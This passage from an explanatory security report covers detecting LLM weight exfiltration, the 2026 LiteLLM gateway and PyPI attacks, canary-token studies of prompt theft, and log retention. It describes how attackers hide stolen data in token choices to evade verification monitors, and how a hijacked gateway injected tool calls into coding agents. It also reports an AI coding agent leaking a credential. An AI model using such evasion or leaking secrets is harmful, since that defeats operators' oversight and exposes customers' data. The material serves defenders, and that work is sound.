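Defenders can also reduce s, the share of the traffic that can carry stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by recomputing answers after the server has sent them.

Their method relies on how engines choose words. For each position in an answer, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the engine picks one using random numbers. These come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. An intruder who controls the engine can ignore the random numbers and choose tokens that spell out a hidden message, for example by writing "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. The text still reads normally. But a defender who knows the seed can work out which token the engine should have chosen:

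1. The gateway records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the answers at random, so that the intruder can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It runs each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model. Since the answer already exists, the model can process all its tokens at once, which is several times more efficient than generating them.
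4. The server uses the original seed to choose a token at each position and compares it with the token the customer received.
5. It flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to have chosen.

Requiring an exact match would cause many false alarms, because rounding differences like those that Weight2Shell exploits also occur between ordinary runs and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were uncertain for this reason. The server therefore estimates whether rounding could explain each mismatch. If it could, the server labels the token safe. If not, the server labels the token suspicious if it was one of the model's top choices, such as the top eight, and dangerous otherwise.

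An attacker can still hide data by choosing among tokens that pass the check. For example, if the server would accept any of four tokens at one position, the choice can carry up to 2 bits. The researchers added up these amounts to find the most data any attacker could send unnoticed.

They tested the method in vLLM with 500 prompts from real conversations and four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for stolen data, which makes a theft at least 200 times slower. The false-positive rate was about 0.01% of tokens according to the main text. The abstract gives 1%, but a later test by other researchers is consistent with the lower figure. Even at 0.01%, about one in 20 answers of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm, so staff would need to look for patterns instead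 of investigating each flagged token.

In the 1 TB example, a 200-fold slowdown turns 6.25 days into 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years. The chance of success falls from 94% to less than 1 in 250,000, and the model would probably be out of date before the theft was complete. The slowdown is 200-fold only if the attacker could use all of the traffic without verification. An attacker who could use only a tenth of it, as Brown and colleagues assume, would have needed 62.5 days without verification, so the slowdown would be 20-fold.

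The verification server can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

This protection fails if the intruder can alter the records, predict which answers the server will check or choose the seeds. The intruder could also send data another way, such as by varying the delay between tokens. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. But it only has to send out its verdicts, so the operator can block nearly all its other traffic. The operator also has to store and protect the prompts and answers. The experiments didn't cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its tokens.

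### Slow leaks and small secrets

Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many answers. An alarm that reacts to single tokens will eventually go off by mistake, and a patient attacker may never produce a token suspicious enough to trigger it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a test that adds up weak evidence over time.

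The test works like a series of bets that the server is compromised. The operator first measures how often answers from an uncompromised server contain mismatches and how close the competing tokens are. The test then starts with 1 unit of evidence, which can grow after an answer with an unusually clear mismatch and shrink after an answer without one. The alarm goes off at 200 units. If the server is uncompromised, the bets are fair at best, and a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. This holds only while the prompts, model and software remain similar to those the operator measured.

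The researchers tried two attacks on four models. In one, the attacker didn't know the seed, so couldn't tell which mismatches would look innocent. The test caught this attack in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers for every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. For comparison, the researchers tried an alarm that went off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues' method labelled dangerous. It missed all of these attacks and went off on all the honest streams, but Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed using the labels that way.

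An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can choose to hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, which makes the mismatches look like rounding errors. The table shows how often the test caught the fastest version of this attack within 250 answers.

| Model | Hidden data (bits per token) | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
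| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They produced roughly three to four times as many mismatches per token in honest use, which made leaks harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design was the cause. The test also missed slower leaks from the other two models, catching only 5.6% of the attacks on Qwen3-32B at 0.010 bits per token.

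A leak of 0.03 bits per token is too slow to be of much use for stealing a large model. If a token is about 4 bytes of text, 10 GB a day is 2.5 billion tokens, and the compressed model in the example would take 18 years to leak. But an attacker could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief might copy encrypted weights from a backup service and then need to leak only the key. Backup systems therefore need their own limits on outbound traffic.

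### Compressing answers to allow a lower cap

If answers took up less space, an operator could lower the cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026) tests several ways to shrink answers.

One method compresses text without changing a word. The sender and receiver run the same small model to predict each next token, and the sender uses fewer bits for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. This reduced chat text to 18% of its tokenised size, and adding small modules trained on particular topics reduced it to about 10%. If such compression let the operator in the example lower the cap from 10 GB to 1 GB a day, stealing the weights, compressed 16-fold, would take 62.5 days instead of 6.25. The chance of success would fall from 94% to 53%.

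Asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduces the compressed size further, from about 7% of the original to 4% on competition mathematics problems. Keeping the most compressible of several rewrites gave accuracy within a few percentage points of picking one at random. That comparison doesn't show that rewrites are as accurate as the full answers, and users might miss the fuller explanations.

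The most extreme method sends only 10 bits. A small model drafts an answer, asks a large model ten yes/no questions about it, and uses the replies to revise the draft. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the large one, on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially couldn't, Haiku's revised answers were right 23 to 72% of the time on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

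Most of this improvement didn't depend on Opus, since Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions. Opus's replies added at most about 9 percentage points on any of the eight benchmarks, and on two of them Haiku did better without them. The answering model could also see the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in normal use. The researchers suggest that a data centre could let its most capable model send only yes/no replies to a smaller model, which would write the text for users. On this evidence, users would often get worse answers than the large model could give directly.

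Compression that preserves every word is more practical, but the operator has to run a copy of the small model outside the protected area to decode the answers. Both copies must make identical predictions, so the rounding differences that complicate verification can also make an answer unreadable. These methods compress only text, so a service that sends images, voice or video from the server that holds the weights would still need a high cap.

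## Detecting an intrusion: the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM gateways

Recomputing answers to find hidden data works only if the gateway's records are accurate, and an intruder who controls the gateway can change them. During 2026, attackers repeatedly targeted gateways that run LiteLLM, an open-source program from the company BerriAI. Most of the attackers wanted keys or free computing time.

LiteLLM lets applications call more than 100 model providers in the same way and can hold a key for each, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. An organisation that hosts its own model may still send some requests to outside services through the same gateway. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that the gateway may have permissions in the organisation's cloud account and connections to internal tools through MCP.

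All prompts and answers pass through the gateway too, so an intruder there can read or change them. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports a demonstration in which a hijacked gateway inserted tool calls that reached agents such as Claude Code. An attacker could use such calls to move from the gateway to the computers where employees run their agents.

### The intrusion Microsoft reconstructed

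Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (26 August 2026) reconstructs one break-in, mainly from records of the programs that ran on the gateway. The intruder probably combined two flaws to get in.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-42271, was in a feature that tests an MCP server before the user saves its settings. Those settings can include a command that starts the server, and LiteLLM ran whatever command it received. Anyone with a valid key could use the feature, even if the key had few permissions. The second flaw, CVE-2026-48710 or "BadHost", was in Starlette, the web framework that LiteLLM uses. A caller could get past the key check with a misleading Host header, the part of a web request that names the site. By combining the two flaws, an attacker without a key could run commands on the gateway.

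According to Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026), LiteLLM fixed its flaw in version 1.83.7 on 8 May, and Horizon3.ai confirmed on 1 June that the two flaws could be combined. By then, an operator who had put off the update because the attack needed a key would have been exposed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited flaws a week later. Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder it describes came in through the exposed gateway, but it doesn't claim to have confirmed that the intruder used these two flaws.

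The intruder first read the gateway's environment variables. These contained keys for model providers, the login for LiteLLM's database and the master key, which gives full control of the gateway. The code that sent the variables out tried three download tools in turn, in case one was missing or blocked. It then fetched a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service and ran it from a temporary folder.

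Next, the intruder removed rival miners' scheduled jobs and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. The intruder also used the stolen database login to copy LiteLLM's tables of models and virtual keys (the keys a gateway issues to its users), then sent the copies out in small pieces. To keep access, the intruder added an SSH key to a service account, hid programs that restarted themselves and marked files as unchangeable to make them harder to delete.

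A miner is the easiest part of these intrusions to notice because it keeps the processor busy. But the attackers stole the keys before mining began, so an operator who finds a miner on a gateway should assume that its keys have been stolen too.

### What the decoys recorded

Wiz's decoy servers recorded attackers using the same MCP test to install a miner. Their command also replied as a real MCP server would, so LiteLLM reported a successful test. Once the miner was running, the command deleted its files, leaving little on the disk to examine. LiteLLM's reply carried the output of the attackers' commands back to them, disguised as a tool description. Outbound rules like Bonn's would have stopped the miner's download but not this reply.

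Wiz also reports that attackers read the master key from the memory of the running gateway. The command Wiz published seems to start a separate Python process, whose memory wouldn't normally contain the key, so that attempt may have failed.

Other attackers used CVE-2026-59822, a flaw that let them access LiteLLM's MCP functions with any token, even a single letter. Wiz lists all versions before 1.84.0 as affected, so a gateway updated to 1.83.7 to fix the first flaw was still vulnerable to this one.

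Wiz doesn't say how many attacks it saw. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code as Root* reports that the company's decoys received 569 requests targeting another flaw between 15 April and 24 May. Each request guessed a master key and carried Python code. Guessing works on some gateways. According to Expert Insights, Wiz scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February and found that 294 accepted the default key from LiteLLM's documentation examples, and 191 of those required no authentication at all.

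Operators often have little time to update. In May 2026, Paganini reported that attackers had exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's key check within days of its disclosure in April. Wiz warns that attackers often work out an exploit from a fix as soon as it appears in the public code.

### The malicious packages of March

Installing the newest version immediately can also be dangerous. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

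The attackers had got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanent and every step of the build had access to them, so a compromised version of Trivy could read them.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, including 1 hour 19 minutes before anyone reported them. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of these versions. Its figure for the time online is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 a minute. The number of affected organisations would be far lower than 119,000, because many downloads come from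 automated builds.

The malware was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro reports that a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch, which first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. It concluded that the attackers probably controlled that account. Closing the warning could have misled users who checked the project's page for news.

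LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pins the version of every package it uses. PyPI recommends using lock files, which record exact versions and hashes, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Security fixes should be exempt from the wait, so somebody has to read the announcement and decide whether a release is an urgent fix, instead of letting a build install the newest version automatically.

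### Which records show an attack

Microsoft, Horizon3.ai and LiteLLM recommend several of the checks in this table. The others follow from what the attackers did.

| Step | Records that could show it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in through the MCP test | Gateway access log: calls to the test feature, odd Host headers. Process events: the gateway starts a shell or downloader | Other flaws leave different entries in the access log |
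| Malicious package | Installation log: version numbers. Outbound connections: an unfamiliar address | Theft from developers' laptops or build machines that nobody monitors |
| Theft of keys from the gateway | Process and file events: a program reads the gateway's environment variables. Outbound connections | Malicious code inside the gateway can read them without starting a program |
| Copying the key database | Database audit log: someone reads whole tables of keys | The login is the gateway's own |
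| Persistence | File events: new SSH keys or scheduled jobs. DNS log: lookups at regular intervals | Changes made before monitoring began |
| Mining | Processor or GPU load without matching requests. Connections to a mining pool | GPU counters don't show a miner that uses the CPU |
| Use of stolen keys | Secret-store audit log. Usage records for each key at the gateway and the provider | The secret store can't record the use of a key outside it |

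The most useful sign of an intrusion is the gateway starting a shell, since this appears whichever flaw the attacker used. It should also cause few false alarms, because the gateway doesn't need a shell to route requests. However, LiteLLM starts some MCP servers as separate programs, so the operator needs a list of the programs to expect.

This check would have missed the start of another intrusion in Microsoft's report, into RAGFlow, a program that helps models search documents. The attacker first got RAGFlow's own server process to contact an outside address, without starting a new program. The attacker did not run code there until several days later, so an operator who investigated unexpected outbound connections would have had those days to respond.

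Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reports how long it took anyone to detect a gateway intrusion, or how often their recommended checks raise false alarms. Microsoft labels some of its searches as having few false positives but gives no rate. The PyPI times measure how quickly someone reported a public package, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a company would notice a break-in on its own server.

### Telemetry and its baselines

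A self-hosted model produces four main kinds of telemetry, in addition to the gateway's access log and the network's connection records:

- Engine metrics are numbers that Prometheus collects from the engine every few seconds, such as how many requests are waiting and how many tokens the model has produced.
- GPU counters measure load, memory use, power, temperature and memory errors.
- Request traces follow one request from program to program and record how long each part took.
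- Operating-system audit events record actions such as starting a program, opening a protected file or changing an account.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is standardising what traces of AI requests contain. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes the model's name, token counts, errors and an identifier for the conversation. Recording prompts and answers is optional, and the document warns that they probably contain sensitive data. The list has no field for who sent the request, so an operator who wants to trace a stolen key should add an identifier for the key, but not the key itself. The conventions are still in development, and TrueFoundry, which sells AI gateway software, advises adopting them but keeping track of the version. If an update renamed a field, an alarm that relied on the old name could stop working without anyone noticing.

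Temperatures, queue lengths and response times are mostly useful for monitoring reliability. They can change during an attack, but far more often the cause is a failed fan or many people logging in at once. Token counts and GPU load are more useful for security if the operator has something to compare them with.

The operator can compare each key's token count with its usual level for that hour and weekday, which takes several weeks to measure. A key that normally handles 2 million tokens on a working day but handles 20 million on a Sunday is worth investigating, although the cause may be a large batch job. GPU load can be compared with its usual level at the same token rate. If the GPUs are normally almost idle without requests, 60% load at 3 a.m. with no requests suggests that another program is using them. Loading a model or running a planned training job can have the same effect, so the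 operator should check the alert against the job schedule.

The miner Microsoft found was tuned for the CPU, so GPU counters might have shown nothing. They also wouldn't reveal a thief who sends ordinary requests with a stolen key, because the load would match the requests. Audit events need a different baseline, which lists the programs each service normally starts and the files it normally opens. The operator can record this on a clean test server and update it with each release. If the server already had an intruder, the baseline would include the intruder's activity.

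### Logs that the server can't rewrite

An intruder with administrator rights can edit or delete any log on the machine. Marking the log files as unchangeable doesn't help much, since the intruder can remove the mark. The server should therefore send each record to a separate log store within seconds.

The server's credential for that store should only let it add records. Many storage services offer a write-once mode, in which nobody can change or delete a record until a set period ends. A different team with different accounts should administer the store, or the intruder may be able to reach it with an administrator's stolen password. The store can also add to each record a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record, which makes the change easy to detect.

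Sending logs to another machine protects the records sent before the intruder took over. In Microsoft's case, it could have preserved the first shell command even if the intruder had later wiped the gateway. But an intruder in control of the server can stop the log program or make it send false records. The server should therefore send a short signal every minute, so that a missing signal sets off an alarm. The operator should also collect network records on separate equipment.

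Prompts don't belong in a write-once store, because the operator may have to delete them after 30 days, as Bonn does. Credentials don't belong there either, so the logging program should remove them from requests before it sends the record.

### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. One key per application is better still, because the logs then show which application leaked a key, and the operator can cancel that key without interrupting the other applications. If a key has a limit of $50 a day, a thief who steals it on Friday evening can spend at most $200 before the operator cancels it on Monday morning. An intruder with the master key could raise the limits or issue new keys, so the operator should set limits with the outside providers as well.

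Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. An intruder on the gateway may still be able to request these keys, as with the key to encrypted weights, but the store logs each request on a machine the intruder doesn't control.

Stolen credentials are less useful if they expire quickly. LiteLLM has since begun replacing its permanent publishing tokens with short-lived credentials that it requests for each release. Some cloud providers let a gateway get temporary credentials in a similar way. If a credential lasts an hour, a thief can't use it after that, but an intruder who stays on the gateway can keep requesting new ones.

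Default-deny egress rules would have blocked all three tools that Microsoft's intruder used to send out keys, as long as the destination wasn't on the list of allowed addresses. A gateway that serves only models inside the company needs no internet access. One that also calls outside providers needs access only to their addresses. The operator should filter DNS too, since the intruders used lookups to signal that their programs were running.

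After a break-in, the operator has to replace every secret the gateway could reach, including the master key, the virtual keys and the database password. The safe order is to disconnect the gateway, cancel the old keys, rebuild the machine from a clean image and only then install new keys. In the RAGFlow intrusion, the attacker had changed the program to copy each provider key when someone entered it, and the change survived restarts. An administrator who entered new keys before rebuilding the machine would have given them to the attacker.

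## Prompt logs as a target: the canary-token study of 2026

After a break-in, an operator can replace stolen keys but can't make stolen conversations private again. Conversations often contain keys too, because people paste configuration files and error messages into chat windows. Old prompts are therefore worth stealing even for a thief who has no interest in the people who wrote them.

Attackers can sometimes get logs without breaking in. In January 2025, Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, the company whose model Bonn ran, was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and API keys in plain text, and anyone who found it could have read or changed the data. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

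### Two million prompts with bait

It is much harder to tell whether strangers are reading prompts inside a service that looks secure than to recognise an open database once somebody finds it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to find out. Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial-security company. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Every prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets planted so that any use of them reveals a leak.

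The bait included web links and keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud. The keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret went into a single prompt, so if anyone used it, Dragos could look up the leaked prompt, the model and router that had received it, and its privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

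A router here is a company that accepts requests and passes them to other companies that run the models. To see where its prompts went, Dragos put the address of an image on its own server into each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, which revealed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

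### Who used the bait

Attackers had broken into at least three providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft, which The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes in the most detail, took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to add new users to keep access. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so Dragos thinks the attacker almost certainly copied those too.

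In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention (ZDR) setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Other people read the prompts without breaking in. On a marketplace where anyone can resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected what customers sent. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in over SSH as the administrator. One router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, so its customers could end up there without choosing to. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

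A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". The program that opened these links also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that host the laboratory's models.

### What a used key proves

Anyone who uses a planted key must have read the prompt or received the key from someone who did. The key doesn't show how the prompt got out, so Dragos inferred that from patterns. Some of the keys stolen in October came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, although KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed this.

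A dishonest employee with access to the same entry point could have left the same pattern. Secrets sent to two different providers turned up together on one rented server, which is better evidence of an outsider because a single employee is unlikely to have worked at both. A shared supplier could also explain it, however. The attempts to add new users rule out an innocent mistake.

Opened links are much harder to interpret than cloud account logins, because security programs open links to check for malware and search tools open them to index the page. Hardly anyone logs in to a stranger's cloud account by accident, although some tools that search for leaked keys test the ones they find.

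One of the leaks involved both carelessness and theft. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that some prompts from June and July had leaked. The company had kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent then published a credential for that repository on GitHub (Faisal, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, 2026). An intruder downloaded the samples, searched them for credentials and tested those they found, five of which were Dragos canaries. Dragos would have seen only that somebody was using its keys, and Together AI found the cause through its own investigation.

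The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt without using the secrets in it, so three breaches is a minimum. Dragos sells security products, but several of the companies involved have confirmed problems in their own systems, which makes the study more credible than a count that only the vendor can check.

### The response from OpenRouter and the providers

Three days after the study appeared, the routing service OpenRouter removed three providers and took 125 endpoints off its list of those eligible for zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution, and the research showed no breach of its own systems. It notified customers who might be affected and is adapting the canary method to keep testing providers. Neither company has named its three providers, so they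 may not be the same ones.

The Chinese company MiniMax said that its security monitor had copied links from some requests into a log and opened some of them, including links from ZDR requests. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Novita, which also offers MiniMax models, confirmed that it had forwarded some requests to MiniMax's own service. Atlas Cloud, another reseller, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three MiniMax models as exposed.

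Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But the link could also have come from a log that held only links, like the one MiniMax describes.

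### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks, a provider with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) summarises the company's notice in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October, after a well-known criminal group had stolen account details, billing information and secrets that give access to other systems. The second began on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruders moved from there to Fireworks' development machines and took datasets and billing records.

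Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how customers used AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of these couldn't be linked to a particular customer. Many of Notion's users had probably never heard of Fireworks, since they had typed their chats into Notion.

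Like Together AI's test samples, the Fireworks data shows how customer information spreads beyond the servers that answer requests. Development machines usually have weaker controls, more software and more people logging in than production servers. An organisation that hosts its own model can easily make the same mistake, for example when an engineer copies a week of real prompts to a laptop to test an upgrade.

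### What changes when the model is in-house

Self-hosting removes the resellers, the undisclosed routers and the provider's programs that open links, provided that the gateway doesn't send requests outside. Dragos still thinks that, for most organisations, it makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The operator holds the same kind of prompt collection that made the providers attractive to attackers, and has to protect it with a smaller security team.

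In November 2026 an intruder broke into the provider NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, an engine that self-hosted systems may also run. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have watched requests as one server processed them. This included requests in a confidential-computing mode, because the flawed software ran inside the protected area. From that server the intruder reached other systems and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read the stored conversations in its separate chat product.

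Before deciding how long to keep prompts, an operator has to know where they are:

- The chat database holds conversations and often uploaded files. Many databases only mark a deleted record's space as free, so the text can stay on the disk until something overwrites it.
- Engine debug logs can contain whole prompts. An engineer may turn on request logging to find a fault and forget to turn it off.
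- Traces contain prompts if the operator enables that option, and they usually go to a monitoring system that more people can read.
- Caches can hold text in two forms. The engine may move its KV cache to disk, and some gateways store complete answers to reuse when a question comes up again.
- A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed, including the requests in progress. Engineers sometimes send these files to the software's developers.
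- Backups copy most of the above. If chats last 30 days and backups last 90, a chat can survive for 120 days.

A simple check is to type a unique, meaningless sentence into the chat and search every disk, log and backup for it the next day. This will catch a forgotten debug log, but it won't find compressed or encrypted copies unless the operator decompresses or decrypts them first. It also can't find the sentence in a KV cache, which stores numbers rather than text.

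### Keeping text or deleting it

Staff who investigate a stolen account want to read the thief's prompts and the model's answers, but a later thief can steal any prompts they keep for this purpose. The options below reduce the harm in different ways, and an operator can combine them.

| Choice | What the operator keeps | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Time, account, model, token counts | All prompts and answers |
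| Redaction | Text without names, keys and similar details | The details removed, including which secrets leaked |
| Sampling | A random share of conversations | Most small incidents |
| Separate keys | All text, encrypted with a key kept elsewhere | Time, quick searches, and everything if the key is lost |
| Short retention | Recent text | Evidence of anything discovered late |

Metadata can show that an account sent 4,000 requests at night, but not whether it was summarising patient letters or writing malware. Metadata can still be sensitive without the text, as with a record that one employee used a model for legal advice every evening for a week.

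Redaction works best on secrets with a fixed format. A filter can recognise most AWS keys by their length and opening letters, but it will miss a patient whom a doctor describes only as "the mayor's wife". The filter has to run before the log program writes the text, since nightly cleaning leaves a day of raw prompts on the disk. Instead of deleting an AWS key, the filter can replace it with an HMAC, the keyed code described earlier for checking messages. Investigators can then see that the same AWS key appeared in five conversations without seeing the key itself.

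If an operator logs a 1% sample of prompts, an intruder who sends 20 has an 82% chance of leaving none in the log. An intruder who sends 500 has less than a 1% chance. Sampling therefore suits an operator who worries more about large-scale abuse than about a single bad request. Together AI's leak came from samples, so a sampled log needs the same protection as a full one.

Operators can best protect old text by having the logging program encrypt each record with a public key, which can't decrypt data, while two people outside the AI team hold the private key. An intruder who takes over the server then can't read yesterday's log. If the operator uses a new key pair each week, destroying a week's private key also makes that week's text unreadable in every backup. This method doesn't work for the chat database, because the server has to decrypt old conversations to show them to users.

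Deleting logs after a short period, such as Bonn's 30-day limit, needs no extra software, but several of the 2026 leaks went undetected for longer than 30 days. An operator that suspects an incident can preserve some of the evidence by immediately suspending deletion for the accounts involved.

These choices limit how much data from before the break-in an intruder can take, but they don't help against someone who copies requests as they arrive, as Dragos's October attacker seems to have done. For most organisations, a sensible combination is to keep metadata for several months, keep full text for a few weeks under a separate key, and keep prompts out of debug logs and traces altogether.

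### Planting canaries in one's own logs

An operator can use Dragos's method on its own server, and with an advantage that Dragos lacked, because it can put a different secret in each place where text is stored:

1. The operator opens a cloud account that contains nothing, creates keys with no permissions, and sets an alert for any attempt to use them.
2. Staff write made-up conversations in which an employee pastes a key and asks for help with an error. They put a conversation with a different key in each store, such as the chat database, the trace system and the prompt log.
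3. They replace the keys every week and keep the old ones active. If someone uses a key from March, the stolen copy probably dates from March, which points to an old backup.
4. They also send some keys through the chat page as ordinary prompts. If a filter removes keys before logging, these should never reach a log. Any use of one means that the filter failed or that somebody copied the request before it got there.
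5. They keep the list of keys and locations on a system that the AI server can't reach.

Canaries also work on a server with no internet connection, because the thief tries the key later, from somewhere else. They can catch an insider who leaves with a copy of the database on a USB stick, which Bonn's outbound rules wouldn't stop. The same approach works outside prompt logs. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool from Tracebit that puts canary AWS credentials into software build systems, the kind of system from which attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

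A few canaries are enough if the thief copies a whole database. If the thief takes a random 1% of conversations, 100 canaries give a 63% chance that the stolen set includes at least one, and 300 give a 95% chance. A stolen canary reveals the theft only when the thief tries the key, which could be hours or months later.

False alarms should be rare, but the operator's own tools can cause them. A program that searches for leaked keys may test a canary, and so may an AI agent that reads the made-up conversation and can run commands. Staff should exclude the decoys from both.

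Someone who steals hospital chats to blackmail patients may never try an AWS key planted in them. A hospital could add conversations about an invented patient and set an alert for when anyone opens them, or give the invented patient an email address that nobody else uses. A message to that address would show that the chats had leaked, though by then the thief might be writing to real patients too.

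## Protecting weights against states: the SL5 draft standard

Canaries are little help against a state, which can run stolen weights on a closed network for years without the laboratory finding out. Prevention therefore matters more than detection here. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a draft standard for preventing theft by states, building on RAND's five security levels.

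### Five grades of attacker

RAND's 2024 report sorts 38 ways to steal weights into nine groups. Some methods are common in ordinary break-ins, such as exploiting unpatched software or using stolen passwords. Others include bribing an employee, reading the signals that equipment gives off, and taking over the building by military force. In interviews, RAND asked about 30 experts from government, security companies and AI laboratories how feasible each attack was for five grades of attacker. Each grade describes a single operation, and the figures are rough upper limits.

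| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies. Also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Ordinary state operations, of which a leading state can run over 100 a year |
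| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The experts judged eight of the 38 attacks infeasible for the first three grades of attacker but feasible for states. They agreed much less about states than about criminals, and several said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. The estimates for OC4 and OC5 are therefore the least certain.

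Each security level from SL1 to SL5 is meant to stop the attacker grade with the same number, from OC1 to OC5. RAND says systems at the first four levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

### What SL1 to SL3 require

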